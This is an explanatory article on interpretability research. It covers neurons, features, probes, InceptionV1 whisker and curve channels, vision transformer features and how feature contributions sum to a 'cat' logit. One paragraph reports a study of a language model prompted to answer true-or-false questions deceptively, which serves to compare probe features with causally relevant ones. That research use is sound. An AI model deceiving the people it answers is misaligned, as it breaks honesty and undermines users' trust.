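# Internal representations in neural networks and how features such as whiskers and paws shape the output

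## What is an internal representation, and what is a feature?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. The input list might hold the brightness values of a photograph, and the output list might hold a score for each possible answer, such as "cat" or "car". The steps in between produce intermediate lists that users never see. Researchers who study internal representations try to find out which facts about the input these intermediate numbers encode and how the numbers affect the answer.

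The unit of the arithmetic is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (which sets how much that number counts, and whether it counts for or against), adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For inputs x, weights w and bias b:

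a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. For example, an invented neuron could have a weight of 2 on a number measuring thin pale lines, a weight of −1 on a number measuring green, and a bias of −1. A patch of a cat's face with lines at 3 and green at 0 gives an activation of 5. A patch of lawn with lines at 3 and green at 6 gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. From these two results, someone might call the neuron a whisker detector.

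A layer is one stage of the computation, a set of neurons that all take the previous stage's numbers as input and compute new ones. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. People choose the number of layers, but a training procedure sets the weights by running the network on a huge number of examples and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers therefore design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. If a trained network contains a whisker detector, it formed during training without anyone designing it.

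### From pixels or words to an answer

An image classifier takes pixels as input and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for each possible next token. To write a story, it picks a token according to those scores, adds it to the text and runs again.

Most language models follow a design called the transformer, which keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer adds to this list. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its second part (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) works on each position separately, with neurons much like the one above. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, if h₀ is the list that stands for the token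 at the start, and Aₖ and Mₖ are what the two parts of layer k add, then after k layers:

hₖ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₖ + Mₖ)

Both sorts of network finish the same way. The raw score for each possible answer is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

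To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of roughly 88, 12 and 0.6 percent. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. So anything inside the network that raises every logit equally has no effect on the answer.

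### Activations as a point, features as directions

A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 numbers for each input. These numbers form a vector, or a point in a space with 500 axes, one per neuron. If two photographs produce nearby points, the rest of the network receives nearly the same input for both, even if their pixels are very different.

A direction in this space is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons. If three neurons have activations 4, 1 and 0, and a direction weights them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the activation along that direction is 2.5. A single neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. Researchers need directions that combine neurons because single neurons often don't match anything a person would name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs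 and the fronts of cars. It suggests that networks may save neurons by spreading each feature over several of them, which is called superposition.

Their essay gave the field much of its vocabulary. Its glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that yields one number per input, and adds that features in a neural network are directions. This definition is so broad that the average of all 500 neurons would qualify. The glossary's narrower term, "meaningful feature", is more useful. It covers only features that really do track something a person could describe, like a curve or a floppy ear, even if they track it noisily. The glossary defines a representation as the whole space of a layer's activations, or equivalently all the features in that layer.

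Features usually matter in combination. A photograph of a cat may activate features for whiskers, pointed ears and fur, and the opening of a fairy tale may activate features for phrases like "once upon a time", for kings and princesses, and for talking animals. A set of features that activate together is a feature group. Each feature is weak evidence of a cat or a fairy tale by itself, since dogs also have fur and history books also mention kings. Observers define these groups, and a network may well have no single neuron for a whole group.

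### Three things people call a feature

In ordinary English, whiskers are a feature of the cat. In interpretability research, "feature" just as often means the neuron that responds to the whiskers, and writers switch between the two meanings. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, points out that *Zoom In* uses both. It says that the early layers of a network "contain features", but also that the network has neurons for recognising "dog related features, including heads", which are in the photograph. Philosophers call what a representation is about its content, and the internal thing that carries the content its vehicle. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the distinction because it separates two research questions: whether a model represents dogs or merely fluffy things (content), and whether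 it does so with one neuron or with a direction across many (vehicle).

Researchers now also use "feature" for every one of the thousands of parts an algorithm produces when it breaks down a layer's activations. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), this is the dominant usage, at least for the output of one such algorithm, the sparse autoencoder. The usage complicates the term because the algorithm returns its parts whether or not each one matches anything in the input. Williams and colleagues note that the experimenter's settings also affect how many parts it returns and how fine-grained they are.

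From here on, "feature" means a neuron or direction in the network whose activation tracks some property of the input, such as whiskers. A decomposition algorithm returns candidate features, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes the label someone attaches to a candidate as a hypothesis about how it behaves. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive. The looser definition used here has the advantage of leaving open whether the network uses each feature.

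### What "abstract" means

A feature is abstract to the extent that its activation stays the same when the pixels or the wording change but the property does not. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of an internal state with the content "there is a cat", which is more useful if it holds from any viewing angle. The invented whisker neuron is not very abstract, because it responds to pale lines and its activation would drop if the whiskers were black.

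For text, the changes that matter are in wording. A feature for the word "princess" need not stay active when the word is replaced with "the king's daughter". A fairy-tale feature should stay active after that change, and also when the princess is replaced with a miller's son. But it should be inactive on a newspaper report of a royal wedding, which contains the word "princess" but is not a fairy tale. The test needs this second condition because without it, a neuron that outputs 5 for every input would count as perfectly abstract.

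### When an activation pattern counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any set of hidden activations a representation. This loose usage becomes a problem when they try to explain a model's errors. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the example of a language model that judges grammar and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, but nobody can check this without an account of what such a representation is. Harding offers three criteria, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding intends these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict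 definition.

Information is the easiest of these to establish. Write Z for the property (whiskers or no whiskers) and h for the activations. The mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once one knows h. If the activations say nothing about whiskers, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. In practice researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts Z from h, and test it on inputs left out of its training. If the probe predicts well, the information is there.

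The pixels of a clear photograph already determine whether the cat has whiskers, and no later layer can hold more information about the photograph than the pixels do. The layers change the format of that information. Baker and colleagues use the eye as an example. Signals leaving the retina carry an object's identity, but it takes heavy further processing to make that identity explicit, meaning that a simple weighted sum could read it out. They distinguish information that is merely present, information in a usable format, and information that the system actually uses. If a simple probe succeeds, it shows that the format is usable. It can't show that the network uses the information, because the researcher added the probe, and the network's own later layers may not perform the same calculation. For example, a neuron could track whiskers perfectly but have no effect on later layers because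 its outgoing weights are zero.

Something similar happens in real networks. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a blank background. Such a network keeps one activation vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector from which it computes the answer. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the total count with over 90 percent accuracy. Yet when they copied those final-layer vectors from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one, the answer stayed at one. The reverse happened in the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly from the object patches, but copying a patch's vector across could change the answer from one to two. They tentatively suggest that by the final layers the network has stopped moving information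 from the patches to the summary vector, so the count is still present in the patches but isn't used. The study tested one small model on toy images, though the pattern held over 20 pairs.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less clear-cut gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they prompted to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features from a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the team ranked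 features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to about 12 percent against 8.5 percent. The probe-only features therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

That leaves the possibility of error, which is harder to define than it sounds. If the invented neuron is given an image of dry grass, with lines at 3 and green at 0, its activation is 5, exactly as for whiskers. We could call this an error, or we could say that the neuron represents thin pale lines, or "whiskers or dry grass", and is right both times. But if we could always reinterpret a detector in this way, no detector could ever be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after Jerry Fodor, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it for machine learning. A common answer, which Nicholas Shea has developed in detail, is that what a state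 represents depends on its function in the system, which evolution or learning can give it. If training settled on these weights because they helped to score cats, and later layers use the activation as a sign of whiskers, then on dry grass the network processes the image as though whiskers were present. That is roughly what Harding means by an incorrect representation.

This answer makes the neuron's label depend on its training history. If the training photographs often showed cats lying in dry grass, responding to grass would also have reduced the error, so it would be much less clear that this response is a mistake.

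*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) requires a representation to carry information and be used, but not to be capable of error, because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on them, while a perfect map held the wrong way round will get its owner lost. Similarly, a classifier can detect whiskers correctly and then weigh them badly, so a wrong label doesn't always mean a faulty detector. But the highway example depends on the rest of the map being incorrect, so it grants that a representation can be wrong. It only casts doubt on whether anyone needs to show that something can be wrong before calling it a representation.

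## What does an image classifier detect between the pixels and the answer "cat"?

Most of what is known in detail about how image classifiers work inside comes from one network, InceptionV1, which Google researchers published in 2014. It is outdated as a classifier, but it is small enough to study piece by piece, and Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours looking at its individual neurons. InceptionV1 scores each photograph against the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The classes include a handful of domestic cats, such as the tabby and the Persian, but no general "cat" class. They also include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which is probably why the network's best-documented animal detectors are for dogs.

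InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each of its detectors, called channels, applies the same weights at every position in the image. A whisker channel gives one activation for the top left corner of the photograph, another for the spot beside it, and so on. In the first layers, each activation depends on only a small area of the image. Later layers combine neighbouring positions, so each activation depends on a larger area, which can eventually cover a whole animal.

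### From edges to heads

The table gives examples from each layer, starting at the input. The examples from mixed4a onwards come from an appendix to *Feature Visualization*, an online article about artificial images that activate particular channels.

| Layer | Examples of what its channels respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | edges at various angles, contrasts between colours |
| conv2d1 | edges, whichever side is darker |
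| conv2d2 | lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | curves, small circles and eyes, triangles |
| mixed3b | boundaries of objects, fur, whiskers, crude small heads |
| mixed4a | dog eyes, birds, bookshelves |
| mixed4b | trees, billiard balls, buildings |
| mixed4c | wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | dog snouts, snake heads, primates |
| mixed4e | cat fur, turtle shells |
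| mixed5a | candles, traffic lights, brass instruments |
| mixed5b | mostly nothing that people can name |

The early layers are the easiest to understand because each detector is only a few steps from the pixels. Each edge channel in conv2d0 responds to a boundary only when a particular side, left or right, is dark. Some channels in conv2d1 combine these two kinds and respond whichever side is dark. About a quarter of the channels in conv2d2 respond to lines. By mixed3a, some channels respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues think these help locate the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

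In InceptionV1, detectors for fur and whiskers appear in the layer mixed3b. The fur channels respond to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head, and they combine simpler fur textures from the layer before. Channel 372 in mixed3b is the nearest thing in the network to the invented whisker neuron of the previous section. A labelling method that measures how well each channel's activations match known objects paired this channel most closely with cats, but researchers who inspected it concluded that it appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Both findings can be true. A detector for left-pointing whiskers will correlate with cats if most such whiskers in the photographs belong to cats, and "cat" may be the closest label available if the list has no entry for whiskers.

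The whisker label is provisional too. It comes from a catalogue of the 1,056 channels in the first five layers, and the researchers spent only a few minutes on many of them.

From mixed4d onwards, channels distinguish kinds of snout and fur, but some also respond to unrelated things, like the channel for cat faces and car fronts. In mixed5b, the last layer in the table and just before the answer, the artificial images are mostly "nonsensical collages", according to *Feature Visualization*, and individual channels no longer seem to match particular ideas.

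### How one layer builds a detector from the last

A convolution works like a template of weights that the network lays over each position in turn. Write h_c(q) for the activation of the previous layer's channel c at position q, and w_c(d) for the weight on that channel at a distance d from the centre of the template. The new channel's activation at position p is

a(p) = max(0, b + Σ w_c(d) · h_c(p + d))

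where b is the bias and the sum runs over every earlier channel c and every place d in the template. This is the same neuron as in the previous section, except that its inputs come from a small square of neighbouring positions.

Negative weights matter as much as positive ones. In an invented example, a 3×3 template applied to brightness has the weights −1, 2, −1 in every row. A pale vertical line through the centre, with brightness 1 on a background of 0, gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An evenly bright patch gives 0 because the weights in each row cancel out. A line down the left-hand column gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Without the negative weights, the even patch would also score 6, and the channel would respond to any bright area.

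The curve detectors in mixed3b follow this principle. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each one prefers a particular angle. Much of their input comes from smaller, cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, through 5×5 templates of weights. When Olah and colleagues plotted these weights for an early and a late detector with the same angle, the positive weights formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The late detector's activation therefore rises with each short piece of curve that has the right position and direction. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative all along the curve, so a line that bends the wrong way lowers the activation. The plots are slightly simplified because they multiply together two steps of weights and ignore the ReLU that the network applies between them.

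Heads take more layers. InceptionV1 has separate channels for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, in two parallel pathways that run over three layers. The channels in each pathway have negative weights on their counterparts in the other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. The pathways then merge in channels that respond to a head facing either way. A stripped-down version shows the effect. If l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same spot, then

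L = max(0, l − r)  
R = max(0, r − l)  
head = L + R

When l is 4 and r is 0, the head channel's activation is 4, and swapping the two values gives 4 again. If both are 4, the activation is 0, so the channel doesn't respond to a jumble of eyes, snout and fur that fits both directions equally well.

The real circuit is less strict than this, because detectors for eyes, fur and snouts also feed into the later head detectors without passing through either pathway. Olah and colleagues were still surprised that training had found such a solution, since a channel that ignored the position of the parts would have been simpler. They call the pattern "unioning over cases", and it is one way a network can form the kind of abstraction described in the previous section. Position also matters within the templates. Channels for a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where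 the head should be. A cat-head circuit of the same kind is plausible, but the worked example is for dogs.

### How researchers decide what a channel detects

People choose labels such as "curve" and "left-pointing whiskers", and they can choose wrongly. To check the labels, researchers compare several kinds of evidence, each of which misses different things.

In feature visualisation, a program usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the channel's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the method shows what causes a response, not merely what accompanies it. If the image for channel 372 contained whiskers but no other part of a cat, that would count against the label "cat". But the method only finds the most extreme response. A channel might also respond weakly to something different that does not appear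 in the image, so researchers sometimes run the program with an added reward for variety. The images can also be hard to interpret. For example, one channel detects dog heads from any angle, and its image has a geometry that no real dog could have.

Researchers also collect the real photographs that excite a channel most. These show how the channel behaves on ordinary inputs, and can reveal a second kind of image that excites it but that the optimised image didn't show. When two things usually appear together, the photographs don't show which one excites the channel. For example, many of the photographs that most excite one of the curve channels show clocks, and researchers need other tests to establish that the channel responds to the curve rather than the clock.

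We also learn little from the top photographs about weaker responses, which are far more common. For that same curve channel, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest responses were reliably to curves. When the team weighted every response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. The other 45 percent came from the remaining images, though many of these contained faint curves that the researcher had overlooked.

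Synthetic images avoid the clock problem because the experimenter can draw a curve on a blank background and change one property at a time. The curve channels respond to drawn curves only near their preferred angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since tiny changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically. However, the experimenter has to think of a property before varying it, and complicated objects take more work. Testing a dog-head channel from every side, for example, requires a 3D model. A simpler test could work for channel 372. A mirrored photograph of a cat in profile still shows a cat, but its whiskers point the other way. A cat detector should respond to both versions, while a detector for left-pointing whiskers should respond to only one.

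The weights provide further evidence. Incoming weights show how the network computes a channel, and outgoing weights show which later channels depend on it. The curve channels feed channels for circles, spirals and 3D curvature, as one would expect of curve detectors. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The copies behaved much like the originals, which is hard to explain if that understanding was badly wrong. But interpreting weights requires already knowing what the earlier channels detect, and each curve channel has many smaller weights that nobody has explained. Olah and colleagues don't rule out that something else also excites the curve detectors, but they conclude that it must be rare or have a weaker effect.

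### The cat neuron of 2012

InceptionV1 learned from labelled photographs, but an earlier experiment at Google had shown that cat detectors can form without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network on unlabelled still frames from 10 million YouTube videos, one frame per video. Training adjusted the network to reconstruct its input from its own activations while keeping most of them small. The network had a billion weights, which was very large for its time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

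The team then searched the network for the neuron that best separated 10,000 images of cat faces from 18,409 other images. The best one was right about 75 percent of the time. Always answering "not a cat" would have been right 64.8 percent of the time, so the neuron had picked up something about cats, but it was a poor detector for practical use. Using the same images to choose the best neuron and to measure its accuracy also inflates the measured accuracy. The effect seems small, because the best neuron in the same network before training, chosen the same way, reached only 66 percent.

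The other images were random ones from ImageNet, so this test could do little to distinguish a detector for cat faces from one for furry faces in general. But when the team optimised an image to excite the neuron, the result looked like a cat's face.

The best evidence that the content of the videos mattered comes from human faces. One neuron detected faces with 81.7 percent accuracy. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames that contained faces, the best neuron reached only 72.5 percent, slightly worse than the best of 100,000 simple filters. A network can therefore form a detector for a common object without labels, but only if the object appears in its training images. DINOv2, a widely used current vision model, also trains on unlabelled images.

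### What current vision transformers detect

Vision transformers have since become a standard design for image models. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch as a token. Attention lets every patch receive information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. The first layers of a convolutional network can detect only small local patterns because each unit covers a small area of the image. A transformer doesn't have this restriction, so in principle it could detect whole cats in much earlier layers.

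In practice it follows much the same order. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compared four transformers with the same 12-layer design but different training. One learned from labelled photographs, CLIP from images with captions, DINOv2 from unlabelled images, and a masked autoencoder from filling in missing parts of images. An automated method gave each neuron the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000 common English words, based on the images that activated it most. The team kept only neurons whose word fitted better than average for their layer, a little over 300 out of 768.

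In the first layer, most labels were colours, and 19 neurons of the model trained on labelled photographs got the word "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers, where colours had almost vanished. The number of different words roughly doubled between the early and late layers. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed a similar progression, which suggests the order doesn't depend on the convolutional design. Dorszewski and colleagues think complex features may need several layers of computation.

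The neurons' labels varied somewhat with the training method. About a quarter of the labelled neurons in CLIP's late layers were labelled with activities, such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often describe what people are doing. In the masked autoencoder, textures and materials took up almost half of the middle layers.

Single words, however, describe neurons only crudely. The list has many colours but no word for a pale line at 30 degrees, so the method may miss edge detectors or label them with a colour. It could also label a whisker neuron "cat", repeating the mistake made with channel 372.

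In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images. They then inspected about 6,600 of these features by hand, 200 per layer. Most features in the early layers responded to colours and lines, and most in the later layers to parts and objects. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the grid of patches. A feature a few layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

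In blind ratings, both the team and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than single neurons. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some features there respond to things with no everyday name, such as the narrow space between two objects.

Automated measures would take much less work than this kind of inspection, but their results don't yet agree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common measures of how interpretable features are in DINOv2 and two other vision transformers. They also added their own measure, which gives a language model captions of the patches in five images that strongly excite a feature. The model generates a guess about what the feature detects and uses it to predict the feature's activations on other images. The established measures correlated neither with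 one another nor with the new one. A claim that one vision model has clearer features than another may therefore depend on which measure the researchers chose.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model and found that the later layers also have more features for broad categories of object, including one that responds to both orcas and grey whales. It found little feature activity in the early layers. Kim and colleagues did find interpretable features in the early layers of their models, but these made sense only patch by patch, so a search for categories of object would miss them.

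Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, found that features in the deeper layers stabilized earlier in training, and more firmly, than those in the shallow layers, even though late detectors depend on early ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on many layers at many stages of training, and treated two features as similar if they ranked the same images high and low. Some features also moved between layers, mostly early in training and more often towards the input than away from it. They examined only the transformer's summary vector, so features that exist only in the patches could behave differently.

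### Tracing one answer back through the layers

A list of features for each layer doesn't show which of them led to a particular answer. For this, Kim and colleagues built what they call a residual replacement model. It represents the residual stream at each layer by its sparse-autoencoder features, plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and it estimates how much each feature affects the answer through each feature in the next layer. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, the estimate is

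I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

Here m is the logit of the class minus the average logit of all classes, because only differences between logits affect the answer. The two fractions are slopes that give the change in m per unit of d and the change in d per unit of u. The last term is the activation of u minus u₀, its median across many images. Suppose that a fur feature has an activation of 5 on one photograph and a median of 1, that each unit of fur adds 0.5 to a cat-head feature, and that each unit of the cat-head feature adds 2 to m for the class "tabby". The connection from fur to cat head then has a value of 2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 4.

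The tracing starts with the few features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then finds the features in the previous layer that matter most to those, and continues back to the first layer. The main worked examples show the same sort of progression, though they are not cats. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in layers 0 to 5 respond to green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and persists to the end. When the team traced a curve feature instead of a class, the connections ran from colour contrasts to lines to curves, much as they do in InceptionV1.

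To test the traces, they measured how much of the class score remained when they kept only the traced features:

faithfulness = (m(traced features) − m(no features)) / (m(whole model) − m(no features))

Over 1,500 images and a range of trace sizes, the average was 94 percent for the model trained on labels, 85 percent for DINOv2 and 82 percent for CLIP. Random features averaged only 27 to 30 percent. Traces through single neurons reached 61, 43 and 32 percent respectively, so the autoencoder features explained the answer better than single neurons did, and were also easier to interpret. The result depends heavily on the method used to calculate the slopes, which are noisy in vision transformers. Without a correction for this noise, the 94 percent falls to 74 percent.

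An intervention gives further support. The trace for a photograph of a freight car included features for wheels, containers and graffiti, which often covers the freight cars in ImageNet. For seven classes with a misleading cue such as graffiti, the team ablated the cue's feature. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 percent, but the model became better at telling real examples of the class from images that contained only the cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model had been using the cue, which could be found by tracing a single image.

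The method is simple because it averages each feature over all the patches and leaves out what the attention parts of the network do. A trace could show that a whisker feature and a nose feature both raised the score for "tabby", but not whether it mattered that the whiskers were next to the nose.

Position can also mislead in a transformer. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, broke DINOv2's activations down into 32,000 features. DINOv2 has no classes of its own, so they added simple classifiers and ranked the features by how much the classifiers relied on them. Many of the results were expected. For example, in a classifier that separates objects from their surroundings, the 50 most important features all follow the outlines of objects.

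For several animal classes, including cats, one of the three features most important for recognising them is active on the patches around the animal but not on the animal itself. Its activation disappears when the researchers mask the cat and leave the background in place, so it isn't detecting the background. Fel and colleagues interpret it as a signal that the object is somewhere else in the image. This is possible because attention can carry information from the patches with the cat to the surrounding patches. Someone who saw only a heat map of the feature's activation would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises cats by their background.

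## How do part features add up to the answer "cat"?

The last step of an image classifier is simple enough to do by hand. By then the network has reduced the photograph to one activation per feature, and it computes the logit of each class as a weighted sum:

z_c = b_c + w_c1·h₁ + w_c2·h₂ + … + w_cn·h_n

Here h₁ is the activation of the first feature, w_c1 is the weight from that feature to class c, and b_c is the bias for class c. Each feature raises or lowers the class's logit by its weight times its activation, and this amount is called the feature's contribution to the class.

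Suppose a classifier has five features, three classes and zero biases, and a photograph of a cat produces the activations below. The numbers are invented, and a real network may not have a paw detector.

| Feature | Activation | Weight to cat | Weight to dog | Weight to car | Contribution to cat | Contribution to dog | Contribution to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
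| Pointed ears | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Fur | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Paws | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Wheels | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | | | | 4.6 | 1.8 | −2.4 |

Softmax gives "cat" about 94 percent, "dog" 6 percent and "car" 0.1 percent.

To see how much the answer depends on a feature, we can ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero (or sometimes to its average) and recalculating. Without whiskers, the logits are 2.2, 1.2 and −1.4, and "cat" falls to about 72 percent. Without paws, "cat" stays at 94 percent, because paws add 0.3 to both the cat and dog logits. Removing fur raises "cat" to 95 percent, because fur adds 0.4 to the cat logit but even more to the dog logit.

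So a feature can raise the score for "cat" and still favor "dog" over "cat", if it raises the score for "dog" more. Its effect on the choice between the two is its contribution to "cat" minus its contribution to "dog". This difference is 1.8 for whiskers, 1.2 for pointed ears, −0.2 for fur and 0 for paws, which add up to the 2.8 by which "cat" leads "dog".

These sums work for logits but not for probabilities. Removing only the pointed ears lowers the probability of "cat" by about 11 percentage points, and removing only the whiskers lowers it by about 23. Removing both lowers it by 53 and changes the answer to "dog". When one class is far ahead, a small drop in its logit barely changes its softmax probability, so the first feature removed seems less important than it is. This is one reason to measure contributions on logits.

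### The same sum in a real classifier

Many convolutional networks add up or average each channel over all positions in the image before the final sum. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that the order of the two sums doesn't matter. If f_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, then, leaving out the bias,

z_c = Σ_k w_ck · (Σ_p f_k(p)) = Σ_p (Σ_k w_ck · f_k(p))

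The bracket on the right is the contribution of a single position to the class, so plotting it for every position gives a heat map of the evidence. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. Both maps used the same activations but different weights. The team could also use the maps to draw boxes around objects, although the networks were trained without boxes. With five guesses allowed per image, the best version failed on 37.1 percent of test images, compared with 34.2 percent for AlexNet, an older network that was trained with boxes.

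The formula also shows that the final sum doesn't depend on where features appear in the image. A whisker channel contributes just as much if the whiskers are in the corner of the photograph, far from any nose. If the network's output depends on how the parts are arranged, earlier layers must detect that arrangement, as InceptionV1 does with its channels for a head attached to a neck.

The sum also works for directions that combine several channels. If a layer's activations are a mixture of directions v₁, v₂, … in amounts u₁, u₂, …, then the first direction's contribution to class c is u₁ times the dot product of v₁ and the class's weights. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, used this to compare images within a class and found that a classifier can give the same answer based on different features.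 The main evidence for espresso was foam in some photographs and the cup's handle in others.

One can also look for the smallest change to the activations that flips the answer. In the worked example, removing whiskers alone does not flip it. The smallest change that produces a tie with "dog" lowers whiskers from 2.0 to about 0.3 and pointed ears from 1.5 to about zero, and raises fur from 1.0 to about 1.4. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) search for such changes in the last hidden layer of real classifiers, then use an image generator to turn the altered activations into a picture. The picture lets people see what the change means, though the generator may also alter details that the classifier ignores.

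### Why earlier layers need more than a sum

The whisker channel in InceptionV1 is several layers before the output, so there is no single weight from it to "tabby". Its effect passes through many other neurons, and because of their ReLUs, it depends on what else is in the image. Suppose that a later neuron computes

head = max(0, whiskers + ears − 2)

and adds its activation to the cat logit. If the ears are at 0, raising whiskers from 0 to 2 does nothing. If the ears are at 2, each unit of whiskers adds a full unit to the logit.

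The simplest remedy is to use the slope at the current image in place of the weight:

contribution of feature j = h_j · ∂z/∂h_j

This is the same kind of slope, or gradient, that Kim and colleagues used in their traces, with the other features in the layer held fixed. A computer can calculate it for every neuron in a single backward pass through the network. In the last hidden layer the slope equals the weight, so this formula gives the contributions in the table. In earlier layers the formula is an approximation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of what would happen if the value went to zero. It predicts the result of an ablation by assuming that the slope stays constant as the value goes to zero.

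*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses activation × gradient to explore InceptionV1. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, it shows that channels for floppy ears helped produce the answer, and traces those channels back to simpler ones. The network has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. A label such as "floppy ears" therefore leaves out some of the information that later layers receive.

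A layer has hundreds of channels, too many to inspect for every image, so the article also grouped them automatically. According to the article, the right grouping depends on the question. Grouping by activation summarises what the network detected, by gradient what would change the answer, and by contribution what produced it. The groups shown in the article were based on activations, and each set applied to only one image.

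*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats estimates of contributions between neighbouring layers as reliable, because the relationship there is almost linear, but treats estimates over longer distances as less certain. One problem is that a slope describes only the effect of small changes to the current activations. If a logit rises with a feature up to a limit and then stays flat, the slope beyond the limit is zero, and so is activation × gradient, even if the feature caused the whole rise.

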